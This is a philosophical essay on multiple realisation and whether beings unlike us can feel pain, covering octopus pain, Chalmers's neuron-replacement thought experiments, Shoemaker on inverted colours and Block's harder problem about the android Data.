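Bechtel and Mundale objected that philosophers describe brains in more detail than pain, and supported this objection with evidence from the study of vision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, neuroscientists learn about human vision largely by studying other species, such as macaques. This research should have failed if each species saw by quite different means. Bechtel and Mundale argued that when scientists describe minds and brains at the same level of detail, they find that the same kinds of mental state accompany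 the same kinds of brain state across species.

A coarse description of pain might say only that it is a bad state that injury causes and that an animal learns to avoid. A finer description might add its stinging quality, its strength and the drugs that relieve it. A coarse description of the brain might mention only damage sensors connected to a centre for learning and decisions, while a finer one would distinguish the human cortex from the octopus's vertical lobe. The table shows what follows from each pairing of a pain description with a brain description, assuming that the octopus does feel something bad and that its pain differs from ours in the finer details.

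| | Brains described coarsely | Brains described finely |
|---|---|---|
| Pain described coarsely | Same state, same realiser | Same state, different realisers |
| Pain described finely | Different states, same realiser | Different states, different realisers |

Only the combination at the top right supports Putnam's argument. The octopus is the same in all four cases, so whether it has "the same" state as a human depends on the description we choose. Some philosophers go further and hold that the word "pain" has no definite reference beyond humans.

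Couch disagrees with Mallatt and Feinberg about eyes in much this way. Couch argued in 2004 that octopus and primate eyes work differently because they have different pigments and retinas, focus light differently and respond at different speeds. In *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness* (2021), Mallatt and Feinberg describe vertebrate and cephalopod eyes as remarkably alike, since both are round and have a single lens that forms an image. These claims are compatible because they describe eyes in different amounts of detail. An engineer could use the coarser description to learn how an eye forms an image, but would need the finer one to learn which colours it can distinguish.

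In 2008 Aizawa replied to Bechtel and Mundale that they had misunderstood how scientists compare brains. Researchers can learn a great deal by comparing two species even if the same function is realised differently in each, so the success of such comparisons doesn't count against multiple realisation. Shapiro is generally sceptical of multiple realisation, but he also criticised Bechtel and Mundale's evidence. They had compared brain areas that different species inherited from a common ancestor, and such areas are likely to work alike. A better test would compare very different brains that produce similar abilities. The octopus seems ideal for this test, if anyone can show that its pain is similar enough to ours.

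Aizawa also argued that even precisely described states can have more than one realiser, because one difference may compensate for another. A short, thin wire can have exactly the same electrical resistance as a longer, thicker one. Mallatt and Feinberg apply the idea to the nerve fibres that help squid and fish to escape from danger. The speed of a signal along a fibre depends on several properties:

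V ∝ (1/C) × √(d / (4 × R_m × R_i))

V is the speed of the signal and d is the width of the fibre. C and R_m are the electrical capacitance and resistance of the fibre's membrane, and R_i is the resistance of the fluid inside. A squid's fibre may be 1.2 millimetres wide and a fish's 0.075 millimetres. If everything else were equal, the squid's fibre, being 16 times as wide, would carry signals four times as fast. The fish's fibre has a fatty coating called myelin, which makes up for the narrower width by changing C and R_m.

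Polger and Shapiro reject the example of the wires because, they say, all wires resist current in the same way, even if their measurements differ. Mallatt and Feinberg answer that extreme values call for quite different designs, and the squid and the fish seem to support this. Their example shows that multiple realisation doesn't always result from a loose description, because "fast" could be replaced by an exact speed. But we can measure the speed of nerve signals in a squid and a fish with the same instrument. We have no such instrument for pain, so we can't tell whether the differences between an octopus's brain and ours cancel out or make its pain feel different.

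Polger replies to Putnam's supporters that people who say an octopus is in pain mean only that its state is similar to a human's, not that it is the same. If he is right, ordinary talk about octopuses doesn't support the claim that a single kind of pain can be realised by different physical states. David Lewis suggested that a brain-state theorist could identify pain in humans with one physical state and pain in molluscs with another, much as a lottery can have different winning numbers in different weeks. This answers Putnam's objection by allowing the brain-state theory to survive even if the physical states differ, but it doesn't tell us whether the two pains feel alike.

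Describing animals in finer detail doesn't always reveal more differences between them. John Bickle has argued that very different animals store long-term memories with the same molecules. Experiments on fruit flies, mice and sea slugs, which are molluscs like the octopus, all implicate a protein called CREB. Schnell and colleagues mention a doctoral thesis that found changes in CREB-related activity in octopuses that had learned to fear something. So some of the octopus's molecules look similar to ours, even though its brain as a whole looks very different. Aizawa objected that these proteins and the genes for them also vary between species. Even if they didn't, shared memory molecules wouldn't show that the remembered experiences felt the same.

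### Traits that evolved more than once

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 500 million years ago. In an interview published by the International Association for the Study of Pain, Crook said that octopuses have nevertheless "managed to evolve much of the same capacity" for pain. Mallatt and Feinberg argue that consciousness arose independently in vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods, after their lineages had separated from an ancestor with no brain. They think consciousness required much the same biological features each time.

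Mallatt and Feinberg develop Shapiro's idea that few designs can do a demanding job. Practical drill bits for oil wells, for example, come in only two types. Nerve connections use energy, so a large brain saves energy if it consists of local groups with many connections within each group and few between them. An animal that moves around to find food also needs detailed information from its senses, a way to rank what matters and a good memory. Mallatt and Feinberg find such features in all three animal groups, including brains with many types of nerve cell, image-forming eyes, maps of the body and surroundings, and large memory regions. Octopus and human brains may therefore have more in common than their anatomy at first suggests.

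Some of this agreement follows from how Mallatt and Feinberg chose the animals. They count an animal as conscious if it builds detailed maps from several senses and can learn new behaviour from rewards and punishments, so it is unsurprising that all the conscious animals on their list have sensory maps and good memories. The shared features that they did not use to select the animals, such as the organisation of the brain into local groups, are better evidence of convergence.

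Mallatt and Feinberg also argue that the mental states must be the same, because animals without them would have lost out in competition. But natural selection acts on what an animal does, so it could favour any feeling that made octopuses avoid injury and remember where it happened. The argument therefore supports the claim that pain plays the same role in different animals much better than the claim that it feels the same.

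Mallatt and Feinberg count even very similar realisers as different, so they don't conclude that conscious brains are all of one kind. They call their position a highly constrained form of multiple realisation. Polger and Shapiro, who also stress these constraints, call theirs a modest identity theory. Mallatt and Feinberg admit that this part of the disagreement may be "merely semantic hair-splitting", but the two sides do disagree about some cases, such as whether bird and mammal brains are different enough to count as multiple realisation.

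Convergence makes the octopus a less striking example for Putnam, but it gives us some reason to expect octopuses' experiences to resemble ours. That reason is stronger if the shared features are the ones that produce unpleasant feelings. The most relevant features would be nerve circuits that mark events as good or bad. Researchers have found such circuits in vertebrates and arthropods, but Mallatt and Feinberg wrote in 2021 that nobody had looked for them in cephalopods. Schnell and colleagues cite a 2022 study that found chemical messengers in the octopus's vertical lobe that probably help signal punishment and reward.

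## Replacing a person's neurons with silicon parts

An octopus's nervous system differs from ours both in its parts and in what those parts do, so it's hard to tell which difference would matter to how its pain feels. The philosopher David Chalmers devised two thought experiments that change only the parts. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), he uses them to argue that what a brain is made of makes no difference to experience as long as it works the same way.

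Chalmers describes a system's functional organisation by listing its parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which each part's next state depends on the other parts and on outside input. The description does not specify what the parts are made of, so silicon chips could in principle share a brain's organisation. Chalmers claims that two systems with the same organisation have exactly the same experiences if they are in corresponding states at the time. Without this condition, a waking man and his sleeping twin would be a counterexample. The description must also be detailed enough to fix everything the systems are disposed to do, and he thinks that for a human brain a description of every neuron would probably suffice.

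### Neurons replaced one at a time

Suppose Chalmers is wrong, and a silicon duplicate of a man would feel nothing. Surgeons could gradually turn the man into such a duplicate. First they replace one neuron with a chip that receives and sends the same electrical and chemical signals as the neuron did. Then they replace the neuron next to it and let the two chips communicate directly. They continue until no neurons remain. The man behaves normally throughout, because each chip affects its neighbours just as the old neuron did.

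He has vivid experiences at the start and none at the end, so his experience must either vanish suddenly or fade. If it vanished suddenly, replacing one neuron would abolish everything he saw, heard and felt, and putting the neuron back would restore it. The surgeons could even replace that neuron in smaller steps, until swapping just a few molecules ended all his experience. Chalmers finds this very hard to believe, because in every known fundamental law one quantity depends smoothly on another.

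If experience faded as silicon parts replaced a person's neurons, there would be a halfway stage. Chalmers calls the patient at this stage Joe and imagines him at a basketball game with a headache. Joe says that the players' uniforms are bright red and yellow, that the crowd is loud and that his head is throbbing, but he sees only a dull pink, hears a distant rumble and feels a slight twinge. He is sane and attentive and reasons as well as ever, yet he is wrong about almost everything he feels and can't find out. Experience also fades when people fall asleep, but their ability to judge and tell things apart fades with it. Chalmers concludes that Joe's experience probably wouldn't fade at all, and that the silicon duplicate would therefore be conscious.

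In John Searle's earlier version of the operation, the patient realises that he is going blind and wants to say so, but hears his own voice report a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's brain could be the thought that he is going blind. His remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done without the operation, and the chips are doing what the lost neurons would have done. Unless beliefs can change without any change in how the brain works, the patient cannot have formed this new one.

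Chalmers accepts that the argument also applies to much odder materials than silicon. In his view, if tiny people replaced the neurons one by one and passed the same signals, the resulting system would also have experiences. Block had treated a similar case, in which the population of China imitates a brain, as an objection to functionalism.

### A switch between two circuits

The first argument doesn't rule out that the silicon duplicate sees blue where the man saw red. Patients with only some neurons replaced might then see shades of purple. They could still be right about which colours differ and by how much, so none of them would be badly mistaken the way Joe is. Chalmers has a second argument for this case.

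The replacement happens in ten stages, each affecting a tenth of the brain. Suppose red and blue are 100 barely noticeable steps apart (an invented figure). The ten stages together have to cover all 100 steps, so at least one stage must change the colour by ten steps or more, which a person could easily see. The surgeons build the silicon circuit for that stage and install it beside the neurons that do the same job. A switch connects either the neurons or the circuit to the rest of the brain.

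The man now looks at an apple while someone flips the switch back and forth. Chalmers supposes that the apple looks red with the neurons connected and blue with the chips connected. But both circuits affect the rest of the brain in the same way, so the man doesn't react or even lose his train of thought. He goes on judging that the apple is a steady red while its colour keeps changing in front of him. Chalmers thinks this is even less believable than Joe's mistake, because the change is sudden and the man is watching for it. He concludes that the apple would look the same whichever circuit was connected.

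The argument has some gaps. If replacing all the neurons with silicon changed the shade a person sees by only a few barely noticeable steps, each stage might change it too little for anyone to see. Bigger stages would help, but replacing half a brain at once might create a new person, and we wouldn't expect a new person to notice a change. Chalmers answers that colour experience may well depend on a small area of the brain, which the surgeons could replace in one stage. The switch also can't show whether experience depends on how fast the parts work or on events in the distant past, though he considers neither likely.

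Chalmers describes his reasoning as a plausibility argument, not a proof. He grants that Joe's mistake and the dancing colours are logically possible, and claims only that the actual laws of nature tie experience to organisation. He can't claim more, because the argument starts from the fact that human brains produce experience, which we don't know by logic alone. His conclusion is weaker than the functionalist claim that pain just is whatever plays a certain role, and even someone who believes experience isn't physical could accept his conclusion.

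### A report that would be the same either way

The man with the switch has both realisers and can compare them, and nobody needs to know which property of neurons, if any, produces experience. This seems to be an advantage over other comparisons, but he can give only one answer. Chalmers acknowledges that "there is no point performing the experiment: we know what the result will be." The rewired ferrets also had two pathways in one head, but they could have gone to either spout.

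If the chips work as intended, the man will report a steady red every time, whether or not his two experiences are alike. The fraction in the odds formula is therefore 1, and his report should not change anyone's mind. Chalmers adds that the man would become more convinced than ever that organisation determines experience, and that the evidence would be hard to dispute. This is too optimistic, because the man would be equally convinced if his colours had changed back and forth.

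If the man said that the apple had turned blue, the surgeons should conclude that the chips weren't functioning as the neurons had. An actual experiment could therefore show whether a chip preserved function, but not whether experience stays the same when function is preserved.

The forum post *Computational functionalism probably can’t explain phenomenal consciousness* reports a related objection from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. Chalmers wants to persuade people who doubt that silicon can be conscious. These people don't believe a silicon person who claims to be conscious, so they have no reason to believe someone who is half silicon. They can still trust other humans, whose brains are like their own, without inconsistency. The objection is a good reason to discount the patients' reports, but Chalmers's argument rests on a different premise, that a rational person who is paying attention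 could not be so wrong about his own experience.

### Real failures to notice

Some people who have gone blind insist that they can see. Chalmers answers that something has damaged the way these patients form beliefs, whereas Joe's reasoning is intact. That seems a fair reply, but healthy people miss things too. In experiments on change blindness, viewers may take many seconds to spot a large object that keeps disappearing from a photograph and coming back, if the screen goes blank briefly at each change. But they see it easily once they know where to look, and the man with the switch is already looking at the apple. Chalmers admits that colours at the edge of vision might change unnoticed, but he thinks it would be odd if the brain's material affected only experiences that nobody was attending to.

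Cataracts are a closer parallel to Joe. A cataract can dull and yellow a person's sight so slowly that, even though she is rational and attentive, she doesn't realise how much it has changed until surgery on one eye lets her compare the two. But a cataract also makes some things harder to see or tell apart, whereas Joe can still distinguish everything he could before, and no comparison will ever reveal his mistake.

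We learn about failures to notice only when something reveals them, such as a second look or a test. A failure that changed nothing in a person's behaviour or judgement would never be discovered, however often it happened. Chalmers says that in every familiar case, conscious beings can generally judge their experiences accurately unless they are distracted or irrational. But a case like Joe's couldn't have become familiar to us, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence that there are none.

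Chalmers also argues that if we doubt the premise, we should worry about our own experiences. Molecules in the brain are constantly changing while the neurons do the same work. If experience depended on such details, the colours we see might be changing now without our noticing. He sees no principled reason to think that silicon could make a difference but changes in neurons could not. But someone who believes that experience requires a certain kind of chemistry does have a reason, because replacing a neuron with a chip changes the kind of chemistry, while replacing one water molecule with another doesn't.

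Sydney Shoemaker had given a different reason to reject the dancing colours in *Phenomenal Similarity*. He imagines people whose colour experiences supposedly reverse every minute while their memories change to hide it. Some feature of their experience may well alternate, but we can define another that stays constant throughout. Because this constant feature explains how they recognise things, tell them apart and remember them, Shoemaker argues that it is what we mean by how things look to them, so we have no reason to say that their colours are changing. If he is right, it makes no sense to say that the apple's colour dances unnoticed, and the man's experience must be the same with either circuit. But this conclusion would then follow from what "looks the same" means, without telling us anything new about silicon.

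### Whether a chip could do a neuron's work

Chalmers assumes that a chip could do everything a neuron does. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, doubts this because neurons do much more than send all-or-nothing electrical pulses. They respond to nitric oxide, which spreads through the surrounding tissue. Cells called astrocytes help regulate the connections between neurons, and in fruit flies they directly control some behaviour, including startle responses. ATP, which supplies cells with energy, also carries signals between them. A chip might calculate the effects of all this chemistry instead of reproducing it. But simulating one interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computing, and the chip would have to keep pace with living neurons.

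According to the forum post, a chip replacing a neuron would need to detect each kind of chemical messenger at every point on its surface and make new messengers out of the chemicals it received. An engineer who built such a chip might simply have built a neuron. The post concedes that the engineer might be able to rearrange some of the chemistry inside the cell without changing how it affects its neighbours.

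Chalmers replies to objections of this kind that if other brain cells matter, the surgeons can replace them too. If no silicon part can do the job, there can be no silicon duplicate, and his principle applies only to systems that share an organisation. Cao agrees that her argument is compatible with his principle. She asks whether different materials can have the brain's organisation, not whether systems that share it have the same experiences.

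This reply protects the principle but may leave it with very few cases to apply to. If only living neurons can do everything neurons do, the principle doesn't help us compare humans with anything made of silicon.

The chips would have less to imitate if they only had to match a less detailed description of the brain, and Cao is agnostic or even optimistic about reproducing very specific abilities under restricted conditions. But this would weaken Chalmers's answer to Searle, who imagines a patient who knows he is going blind without saying so. Chalmers ruled this out because nothing in the brain's workings had changed. If the chips leave something out, the patient's new belief might consist in that difference, even if it never affected what he said.

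### From one life to two people

Chalmers's switch compares experiences within one life. Shoemaker thought that if such comparisons make sense, comparisons between people should too. He starts from Wittgenstein's example of a man who says that today everything red looks blue to him and everything blue looks red. Behaviour could support the man's report. In Shoemaker's example, someone keeps stamps in a yellow box and paper clips in a blue one. If he reaches for the blue box after addressing an envelope, that is some evidence that blue things now look to him as yellow things used to. Shoemaker (1975) argues in *Functionalism and Qualia* that even an animal could provide such evidence. It might suddenly start responding to blue things as it had learned to respond to yellow ones, and seem surprised when it got no reward.

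The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument in four steps:

1. A person's colours could be exchanged overnight.
2. He could then learn to use colour words as others do, while remembering that things used to look different.
3. He could next lose all memory of how things used to look, so that he behaved as if only his memory had changed.
4. If someone could reach this condition, someone else could be in it from birth. That person's colours would differ from other people's, but his behaviour would give no sign of it.

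Critics have questioned the earlier steps. Shoemaker (1996), in *Intrasubjective/intersubjective*, reports the objection that the man in the first step might be misperceiving colours, seeing red things as blue. If so, his experiences might return to normal once he adapted. The third step has a similar problem, because someone who has lost his memories and uses colour words normally has no sense that anything is wrong, and his experiences may in fact be normal.

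A supporter of the Frege-Schlick view can accept the first three steps, because they concern a single life, but rejects the fourth. Some philosophers have rejected the fourth step because nobody could verify that two people's colour experiences differed. Robert Stalnaker gave a different reason, which Speaks (2009) summarises in *Interpersonal comparisons of phenomenal character*. He suggests that when we talk about how an experience feels, we are talking about how it relates to the same person's other experiences. Economists often treat utility, their measure of how strongly people prefer things, in a similar way. A woman's choices can show that she values a holiday more than a new coat, but not that she values it more than her neighbour does, because her utility numbers express only how her own preferences are related. Similarly, someone who thinks that space consists only of relations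 between objects can say how far apart two stars are, but not where the whole universe is.

These comparisons show that the view is coherent, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out an awkward consequence. It is true that tomatoes look red to most people, and this seems to compare their experiences. A supporter of the view has to deny that "looking red" picks out a quality those experiences share. Lycan (2007) sides with Shoemaker in *Stalnaker on zombies*.

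### Defining similarity by what it does

Exchanged colours were a problem for Shoemaker too, because he was a functionalist. If red and blue experiences could swap causes and effects, a functionalist could not use those causes and effects to tell which was which. In *Qualia and consciousness* (1996), he accepted that functionalists cannot define individual qualities, but he thought they could still define how similar two experiences are.

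In *Functionalism and Qualia*, Shoemaker proposes defining similarity between experiences as the relation that tends to make people believe that the objects they perceive are alike. When someone sees a tomato and a cherry together, the similarity between the two experiences tends to make him believe that the fruits are alike. It can do the same if he sees one and correctly remembers the other. The definition isn't circular, because these beliefs are about the fruits and not about whether the experiences are similar.

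The philosopher Gareth Evans thought Shoemaker's account was still circular. Any two objects are alike in some way, so Shoemaker has to specify that they seem alike in their perceptible properties, and "perceptible properties" may just mean the properties that give people similar experiences. Shoemaker wasn't sure he could avoid the circularity, but he doubted it would do any harm.

Shoemaker also argued that a state with all of pain's effects would have to feel like something. Pain makes people believe that they feel a certain way, so such a state would produce that belief too. If it could do so without any feeling, people couldn't know even that they themselves had feelings. Shoemaker would therefore deny that Block's ersatz pain is possible. If the stranger at the stove were a functional duplicate of the woman, its burn would feel like something, and would be more like a scald than an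 itch. But Shoemaker's definition would leave open whether its burn felt the way hers does, because the definition covers only experiences that one person can have or remember together.

Suppose we say that two people's experiences are alike when the same kind of physical state realises them, and that one person's experiences are alike when she can't tell them apart. Speaks calls the conflict between these rules Shoemaker's paradox. Consider a woman and a duplicate whose colour circuit is made of silicon. By the first rule, an apple looks different to the two of them, because their circuits differ physically. Now suppose we install the duplicate's circuit in the woman's brain and use a switch to change her over to it. She notices no change, so by the second rule the apple looks the same to her as before. But she is now using the duplicate's circuit, so by the first rule the apple should look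 to her as it looks to the duplicate, which is different from how it looked to her before.

Chalmers would give up the first rule, since he thinks that organisation matters and material doesn't. Stalnaker takes the paradox as support for the Frege-Schlick view, on which no one, including the woman, can meaningfully ask whether the apple looks the same to her and to the duplicate. Speaks describes a third response, close to common sense, on which the woman knows how the apple looks to her, even if she can't put it into words, and it looks the same to the duplicate if it looks *that* way to the duplicate. We can then ask whether an experience like hers must have the same realiser, without defining likeness in terms of realisers. This response makes sense of her question but gives her no way to answer it.

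## An android that behaves as we do: Block's harder problem

Block's harder problem concerns an android that matches us much more loosely than Chalmers's silicon duplicate, which matches a person neuron by neuron. He takes it from an episode of *Star Trek: The Next Generation* in which a court must decide whether a scientist may switch off and dismantle an android officer, Lieutenant Commander Data, when the scientist doesn't know whether he can reassemble him. Block ignores Data's superior reasoning and weaker emotions. He stipulates that Data's states have all the causes and effects that we recognise by common sense in our own, along with anything that follows from these, and that the likeness goes no further. If Data injures his hand, he moans, protects it and wants the trouble to stop. But his state need not obey the laws of pain that psychologists could discover only by experiment.

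The name alludes to the "hard problem" of explaining why a particular brain process goes with a particular feeling rather than a different one or none. Someone could be puzzled by that while thinking only about herself, whereas the harder problem is about what she could know of a being unlike her. It is also narrower than the question of how anyone knows that other people have minds. Block doesn't doubt that they have minds, or that rocks and laptops lack them. Following Elliott Sober, he finds it plausible that we can infer other people's experiences from their behaviour, because similar behaviour in related creatures probably has a common cause. Once we learn that Data isn't related to us and works quite differently inside, we have much less reason to infer his experiences from his behaviour.

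### An android whose insides give no clue

Suppose we opened up an android and found that all its states were of the kind that, in humans, regulate blood sugar or the pituitary gland. Such processes continue in people in an irreversible coma, and nobody feels them. The discovery would weaken the case that the android was conscious, even though its behavior hadn't changed. It wouldn't prove that the android felt nothing, because the same process might do something else in a different setting.

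Block wants an android whose insides give no such clue. He stipulates that Data's mechanisms, which might be silicon chips, have nothing in common with our brain mechanisms except what toasters also share, such as being made of molecules. He also excludes an android controlled by little people inside it, since that would raise the same doubts as his older example of the population of China. He promises to exclude any other revealing mechanism that someone thinks of.

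His argument then has four steps:

1. We have no reason to think that such an android is impossible.
2. His likeness to us is a reason to think he is conscious, but other discoveries could cancel this reason without showing that the likeness was false.
3. The fact that he works by fundamentally different physical means is not, by itself, a ground for rational belief that he lacks consciousness.
4. We have no conception of what would be a ground for rational belief that he is conscious, or that he isn't.

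Block uses "ground of rational belief" to mean something strong enough to allow knowledge, though it may fall short of certainty. A mere reason for believing something counts in its favour but doesn't allow knowledge. A wet pavement is a reason to think it has rained, but someone may have washed the street, so a person who has seen only the pavement doesn't know that it rained. A person who watched the rain from her window does know. Data's moans are a reason to think he feels pain, and his silicon brain may be a reason to think he doesn't, but neither is strong enough for us to know whether he does.

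The claim that Data is possible is fairly modest. Data's chips only have to produce the pattern we know about through common sense, and there may be many ways to do that. They don't have to do everything a neuron does, which Cao doubted a chip could do.

Block argues that feelings may drive our behaviour while something else drives Data's. He is answering the objection that Data's similar behaviour probably has a similar cause, since experience helps to cause ours. He compares two computers that carry out the same computations, one using electricity and the other using fluid in pipes. The fluid drives the hydraulic computer, but it would be a mistake to infer that there must be fluid in the electronic one.

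### Looking for a test

Block treats the last and boldest step as a premise that should become obvious on reflection, not as something he can prove. Martine Nida-Rümelin suggested the word "meta-inaccessible" for Data's consciousness, because we lack the evidence and have no idea what it would be. John Searle had written that it is an empirical question whether a machine made of some odd material, such as beer cans, has the same causal powers as a brain. Block agrees that the answer doesn't follow from the meanings of words, but asks how anyone could test it. Searle suggested that he would know if he were the machine, but even if that is true, it doesn't help anyone else find out.

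A science of consciousness has to start from creatures we already take to be conscious, which means ourselves and animals with similar nervous systems. A theory that also covered beings like Data would need evidence about them, but we can't use them as evidence until we know whether they are conscious.

Some apparent tests fail for this reason. In humans, how strong a sensation seems depends on the strength of the stimulus according to a power law:

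perceived intensity = k × (physical intensity)ⁿ

Here k is a constant, and the exponent n differs between the senses. If n is one third for brightness, a light must be eight times as strong to look twice as bright. The law even applies to how full a mouth feels when stuffed with wads of paper. Suppose we found that Data's responses didn't follow it. Roger Shepard argued that the law should hold for any creature that evolved naturally, but Data didn't evolve. Block points out that we would have to know whether this is a law of consciousness or only a law of the way human bodies produce it. Knowing whether Data was conscious would help us decide, but we can't answer either question without first answering the other.

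A more direct test would connect a woman's brain to that of the android, Data, so that she seemed to see through his eyes. Block grants that this might be some evidence that Data is conscious, but her brain could be supplying whatever his lacked. Similarly, blind people became aware of objects through Bach-y-Rita's camera, and nobody concluded from this that the camera was conscious.

Block doesn't claim that the problem is permanent. We might find, for example, that human consciousness depends on a certain kind of oscillation, and that some silicon creatures have that oscillation too. But then we would face the same question about creatures that behaved like us but lacked it.

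### "Our realiser or his"

Block thinks the problem is especially awkward for phenomenal realists who also accept what he calls naturalism. Naturalists assume, unless they find good evidence to the contrary, that consciousness has a scientific nature and that similarities between conscious states do too. If the woman and Data both feel pain, naturalists should expect them to share some scientific property that explains the similarity. But Block has described Data so that there is no obvious candidate for this property.

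One response is disjunctivism, the view that the property we share with Data is just having either our realiser or his. This view is consistent. Economists recognise many properties, such as being money, that have no single physical basis, and pain might be another. Block objects that even if disjunctivism were true, we could never have good enough reason to believe it.

The case of water shows why. We accept that water is H2O because the identity gives us explanations we would otherwise lack, without taking away any that we had or creating new puzzles. For example, as water cools, its molecules slow down and more of the bonds between them hold, until they form an open lattice that is less dense than the liquid. If ice is this lattice, and liquid water is the same molecules without it, we have explained why ice floats. If water and ice merely accompanied these arrangements of molecules, we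 would have explained only why something that accompanies ice floats on something that accompanies water.

"Our realiser or his" gives us no such explanations. Molten glass also hardens as it cools, but without forming a lattice. We could define freezing as "forming a lattice or hardening like glass", but we prefer to call these two different processes. Block says that glass is therefore not strictly a solid. That is doubtful, since many scientists call glass an amorphous solid, but they still distinguish how it hardens from how water freezes. The example suggests that when two processes are fundamentally different, scientists usually look for two explanations, even if their results are partly alike. We would also have to know that Data's states were conscious before we could argue for the disjunctive identity at all.

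The disjunctive identity would also make some reasonable questions meaningless. Once historians learn that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens, they can explain why Twain and Clemens always lived in the same city, but it makes no sense to ask why Twain was Clemens. Likewise, if pain just is "our realiser or his", it makes no sense to ask why these two mechanisms produce the same feeling rather than different ones. Phenomenal realists think this is a good question. Block sees no reason for them to give it up to save physicalism when dualism, the view that experience is not physical, offers at least some hope of an answer.

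### Why experience may not be like jade

Jaegwon Kim drew a different lesson from multiple realisation in 1992, using the example of jade, which can be either of two minerals, jadeite or nephrite. If geologists tested hundreds of pieces of jade and every piece happened to be jadeite, they would have no reason to expect the same results from nephrite. Jade is therefore not a kind of thing with its own scientific laws. Kim argued that the same is true of a mental state with very different realisers. If humans and Martians think by different mechanisms, human thought and Martian thought should have separate sciences, and the word "thought" marks only a superficial likeness between them.

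Block accepts this about thought, at least for the sake of argument, but not about experience. In his view, the likeness between two feelings is real and doesn't depend on our having one word for both. He therefore can't accept separate sciences of human and android feeling that leave unexplained what the feelings have in common. If the same feeling always accompanied either our realiser or Data's, he would sooner conclude that the disjunction of the two, odd as it looks, was a genuine scientific property.

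This reply depends on phenomenal realism. Someone who thinks there is no further fact about whether Data's state is the same as ours can treat "pain" as Kim treats "jade". But phenomenal realists can't escape the problem by dividing pain into human pain and android pain, because they can still ask whether the two feel alike.

### Pain as its familiar causes and effects

The other option is to say that pain is the surface function itself, which the woman and Data share by definition. Block calls this superficialism. Some functionalists think superficialism follows from the meaning of "pain", but a phenomenal realist would have to present it as a discovery about the world.

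Suppose psychologists found that pain makes sounds seem higher in pitch. If pain is partly a disposition to moan, that may explain why people in pain moan. But it doesn't help explain the change in pitch, which is not part of the surface function. Pain's effects would then need two kinds of explanation, depending on whether they were already common knowledge. It's hard to see why that should affect how they are explained, especially since common knowledge changes. If the discovery about pitch became common knowledge, nobody would think that pain itself had changed. Block doesn't consider the objection conclusive, but he thinks superficialists would need to find large explanatory advantages to outweigh it.

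A superficialist could try to avoid the objection by identifying pain with all its effects, including the one on pitch. But Data has chips instead of neurons, so some of the less obvious effects of his states will differ from those of ours. This definition would imply that he can't feel pain just because his insides are different, and whether that difference matters is the point in dispute.

Nida-Rümelin pointed out that Data may share other properties with us. Because Data is like us in the ways known to common sense, he must also be like us in a vast number of other ways, and any of these might be what consciousness is. Block can dismiss some of them, such as having complex inputs and outputs, because unconscious computers have those too. He admits that others may be harder to dismiss. His argument would be stronger if he could show that none was a plausible candidate, but he doesn't attempt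 a complete survey.

### Why the question stays open

If we ignore disjunctivism and superficialism because nobody could know them to be true, a naturalist should assume that Data isn't conscious. But there is no evidence against either view, so whether Data is conscious remains an open question. Block thinks that naturalists who are phenomenal realists must accept both conclusions. They must also accept physicalism as their working assumption, with no idea how to find out whether it holds for beings like Data.

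Many critics replied that a mere possibility can't threaten physicalism, just as our being able to imagine an object with mass travelling faster than light is no reason to doubt relativity. Block answers that relativity gives us a reason to think such an object impossible, whereas physicalism gives us no reason to think a conscious Data impossible. If a prosecutor at Data's trial admitted that she had set aside two theories on which he might be conscious only because she couldn't see how to test them, Data could reply that he didn't know how to test whether she was conscious either.

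There is also a more positive reason to take Data seriously. Suppose we ask him whether red is closer to purple than blue is to yellow. People answer such questions by drawing on a rich set of colour experiences that are related to one another in many ways. Because Data answers as we do, he must have inner states with the same structure. Block thinks that anyone who knows such a structure from the inside has to consider the possibility that Data knows his in the same way. Data is much easier to dismiss if we think only of a machine that says "ouch" when pricked with a pin.

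This is a good reason to keep an open mind, but not much more. As with GPT-4's colour ratings, Data's answers would be weak evidence if he had learned them from human writing. Even if he worked them out by looking at colours, we couldn't tell whether the states he compared felt like anything.

### Function as a sign of physical likeness

Brian McLaughlin objects that Block has misunderstood why similar behaviour matters. McLaughlin holds that someone's behaving as we do is evidence that she is physically like us, and that this physical likeness is our reason for thinking her conscious. On this view, once we learn what Data is made of, his behaviour no longer gives us any reason to think he is conscious.

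McLaughlin supports this with cases in which behaviour and physical make-up support different conclusions. Newborn babies and paralysed patients with advanced Alzheimer's disease behave very differently from most adults, but we are confident that they have sensations because their bodies are like ours. A robot that did everything a baby does would give us little reason to think that it felt anything. He concludes that physical make-up outweighs function, and that we should judge Data not to be conscious.

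Block replies that Data does share a physical basis with us if disjunctivism or superficialism is true, and that McLaughlin has given no argument against either. He agrees that physical likeness is a large part of our evidence about other minds but denies that it is all of it. Two beings that behave alike but have different mechanisms may still have similar experiences, and those experiences may explain the similar behaviour. Block adds that behaviour can reveal how a mind is organised. Nineteenth-century scientists, for example, worked out opponent-process theory long before anyone had found the nerve cells involved. They relied partly on everyday observations, such as the fact that some colours look both red and blue but none looks both red and green. If Data's colour judgements follow the same pattern, his colour vision probably shares some of the abstract organisation of ours.

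McLaughlin's examples are convincing, but they don't quite support his conclusion. The baby and the patient show that physical likeness can be enough when behaviour is different, not that behaviour is useless as evidence when physical likeness is absent. The robot baby is meant to show this, but a newborn does so little that a fairly simple machine might imitate it, whereas Data can discuss his own injuries and compare colours he has never seen side by side. McLaughlin is right, however, that Block's opponents need a reason to treat such abilities as evidence that doesn't depend on our being built alike.

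### Giving up one of the assumptions

Block argues that the harder problem arises if we accept phenomenal realism and naturalism and reject scepticism. He doesn't claim to have proved phenomenal realism. Deflationists, who define consciousness in terms of function, thought or representation, can accept his argument and reply that if phenomenal realism leads to a question nobody can imagine how to answer, perhaps we should reject it. For a functionalist, once we know that Data's states play the right roles, there is nothing left to find out.

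Whether this reply is good depends on how bad it is for a question to be unanswerable. Some facts about the distant past have probably left no trace, and we don't conclude that they were never facts. But in those cases we know what evidence would have settled the matter, such as a footprint or a letter. With Data, even a complete record of everything he does and contains would not be enough, which makes the deflationist's suspicion more reasonable. The deflationist also faces a difficulty, because if we found that all Data's states were of the kind that control our blood sugar, she would have to say that this gave us no reason at all to doubt that he felt pain.

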